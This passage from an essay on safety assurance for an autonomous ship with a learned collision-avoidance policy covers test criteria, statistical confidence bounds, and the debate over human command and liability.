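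- The ship is at least 2 miles from land and shallows, and outside traffic lanes and narrow channels.
- Visibility is at least 5 miles and the wind is no stronger than force 6.
- No more than eight other vessels are within six miles.
- The radar, cameras and AIS receiver are all working.

People navigate the ship everywhere else. The main claim is that, within this envelope, the ship will have at most one serious collision per 500 ship-years, the illustrative rate used earlier for conventional ships. The ship makes 1,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year. The numbers in the table are also invented, but a real file would need numbers of this kind.

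| Claim | Evidence | Pass criterion | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data cover the envelope. | An independent radar and camera survey of the route in all four seasons | 300 encounters, none of a kind missing from the training data | A kind of encounter, such as a tow, that the policy never trained on |
| The manoeuvres satisfy independent experts. | Ten captains score 300 encounters without knowing whether the policy or an officer steered | Acceptance no more than 5 percentage points below the officers', with 95% confidence, and no manoeuvre that most of the panel calls dangerous | One type of encounter in which the panel keeps rejecting the policy's choice, whatever the average |
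| The search for failures has measured coverage. | A separate team searches the policy, and copies of it with planted faults | All 59 planted faults found, and no failure in the policy that a competent officer would have avoided | A second team finds such a failure by another method |
| The simulator matches the sea. | Predictions for 60 manoeuvres, recorded before the ship makes them, and a comparison of simulated with real traffic | Every position within 100 metres of the prediction after ten minutes, and other ships' turns at similar ranges to those in the records | An error large enough to turn a simulated pass into a failure |
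| The system detects unfamiliar cases. | 600 staged cases of kinds that the developers have not seen | No misses, alerts early enough for the officer to pass a mile clear, and at most one false alert a day | Any kind of case that the monitor misses |
| The fallback works. | 60 unannounced drills at sea, some of which nobody answers | The officer takes control within five minutes or the ship reaches a safe fallback state, every time | A drill in which the fallback increases the danger |
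| Updates trigger retesting. | A log of every software version and its tests, which an outside auditor checks | No version steers until it has passed the tests again, with new encounters and new faults | One untested version in control of the ship |

HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) distinguishes a road vehicle's design domain, which is what its designers intended, from its "target operating domain", which is where it will actually work. The two may not match, and the survey addresses that difference. If 300 encounters bring no surprises, then by the rule of three up to 1% of encounters could still be of a kind not accounted for, which on this ship is up to ten a year.

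The monitor has to catch those ten. Suppose one in 50 misses leads to a serious collision. If the monitor missed 5% of them, the ship would have 10 × 0.05 / 50 = 0.01 such collisions a year, or one per 100 ship-years, which is five times the limit for all causes. If it missed none of 600 staged cases, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.5%. At that rate there would be one collision per 1,000 ship-years, which is half of what the main claim allows. One in 50 is a guess, and if the true figure were one in ten, the miss rate would need to be five times lower.

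The tests with the captains allow for some chance variation. If the difference between the policy's and the officers' scores has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across encounters, the margin of error over 300 encounters is

1.645 × 30 / √300 ≈ 2.8 points

The policy could therefore score 2 points below the officers and still pass, but it would fail at 3 points below. The panel should include captains of different nationalities and from different companies.

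The number of planted faults, 59, comes from a similar calculation. A search that finds 95% of such faults has slightly less than a 5% chance of finding all 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. If it does find them all, testers can be 95% confident that it finds more than 95% of faults like these. But people plant faults they can imagine, and nobody would have thought to plant KataGo's weakness to large rings of stones. The second team's search is therefore important, and that team should get enough time and computing power to train its own adversaries.

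The traffic records used to check the simulator show how officers behave around crewed ships, but officers may act differently around a ship they know is autonomous. Only sailing the ship among them can show whether they do. The provisional certificate could allow this, and the Code calls for additional protection during such tests, which here would mean an officer watching on the bridge.

A good system can fail one of these tests. A monitor that misses only one unfamiliar case in 1,000 would fail the 600-case test about 45% of the time, so the company would want to try again. But retrying also gives a worse monitor more chances to pass. One that misses one case in 200 has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt and a 22% chance of passing at least once in five. The file therefore has to report every attempt, including the failures.

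This file is weakest on familiar encounters. After the allowance for unfamiliar ones, the main claim permits one serious collision per 1,000 ship-years, or about one per million familiar encounters. The captains' 300 encounters are far too few to show a rate that low. Three million simulated encounters without a collision could show it, but only if the simulator is accurate in the one-in-a-million cases. Computers can run that many encounters, but sixty manoeuvres at sea can't establish that the simulator is accurate in such rare cases. The company would have to argue that the policy leaves wide margins, that a safety filter catches many of its mistakes, and that the officer catches some of the rest. These protections can fail together, for example when a small boat appears on neither the radar nor the cameras. A careful regulator might then approve the ship only with an officer on the bridge,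 and review the decision as data accumulated.

### The dispute over approval

Supporters of approving learned judgement on sufficient evidence can point out that the Code is neutral about technology. They can argue that if a policy handles encounters as well as good officers do, it shouldn't matter whether anyone can write down how it does so. Programmers can't list every situation in which a ship should depart from the COLREGs. Officers make mistakes, so a regulator who demands near-perfection from machines may keep less safe ships in service.

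The main objection is that a learned policy may fail in ways unlike anything in its tests. If independent teams kept finding beginners' mistakes after each round of retraining, as they did with the Go programs, supporters would have good reason to give up on approval for that kind of policy. They should also reconsider if captains scored a programmed planner as highly as the learned one in encounters with several ships, because learning would then add uncertainty without a clear benefit.

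A more cautious approach is to use learning for perception and leave the decisions to programmed rules. Testers can check a camera system's detections against the boats that were actually there, whereas experts often disagree about when a ship should turn. People can also read and correct a programmed rule, as the mistakes in the learned and handwritten COLREGs rules showed. Japan's autonomous ships appear to follow this approach.

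But the line between perception and judgement is less clear than this suggests. A camera system that decides whether a trawler is fishing or heading home also determines which vessel has to give way. Weber and colleagues also found that programmed rules can produce poor decisions. People who hold this view should change their minds if a learned policy clearly outperformed the best programmed planner in blind scoring of difficult encounters, and if equally thorough searches found no more serious failures in it than in the planner. They would have little reason to if the learned policy did better only in simple crossings, which programmed rules already handle fairly well.

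One compromise is to let the policy decide but add a safety filter, although a strict filter would stop the policy from departing from a rule when good seamanship required it.

The MASS Code keeps a human in command. The International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the International Transport Federation and the Nautical Institute represented shipmasters and seafarers in the debate on this by co-sponsoring *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) with Germany and others. The practical argument for human command is that a person can recognise a situation nobody planned for. This argument is strongest when the officer has been following the traffic and weakest when an alert wakes someone up. Human interventions can also create danger, as some did in the Norwegian experiment.

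Trials could test how much the human contributes. Suppose officers intervened 200 times, and experts reviewed simulations of what would have happened without each intervention. If they judged that 80 interventions prevented danger, 10 caused it and 110 made no difference, that would be a strong reason to keep the officer. If instead 10 prevented danger and 80 caused it, the officer would be making the ship less safe, at least with that alert system and training. The company should then try to improve both before removing the officer, who might do much better with five more minutes' warning.

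Human command also makes clear who is accountable for the ship, and no trial can show whether a machine should take over that role. National Law Review reports that the IMO's Legal Committee thinks existing liability treaties can largely accommodate autonomous ships, but that concepts such as "fault" and "negligence" need reconsideration when autonomous technology causes harm. Blaming a master who had no realistic chance to intervene would make little sense. Lawmakers could make the owner or the developer liable instead, whether or not a master remained in command.
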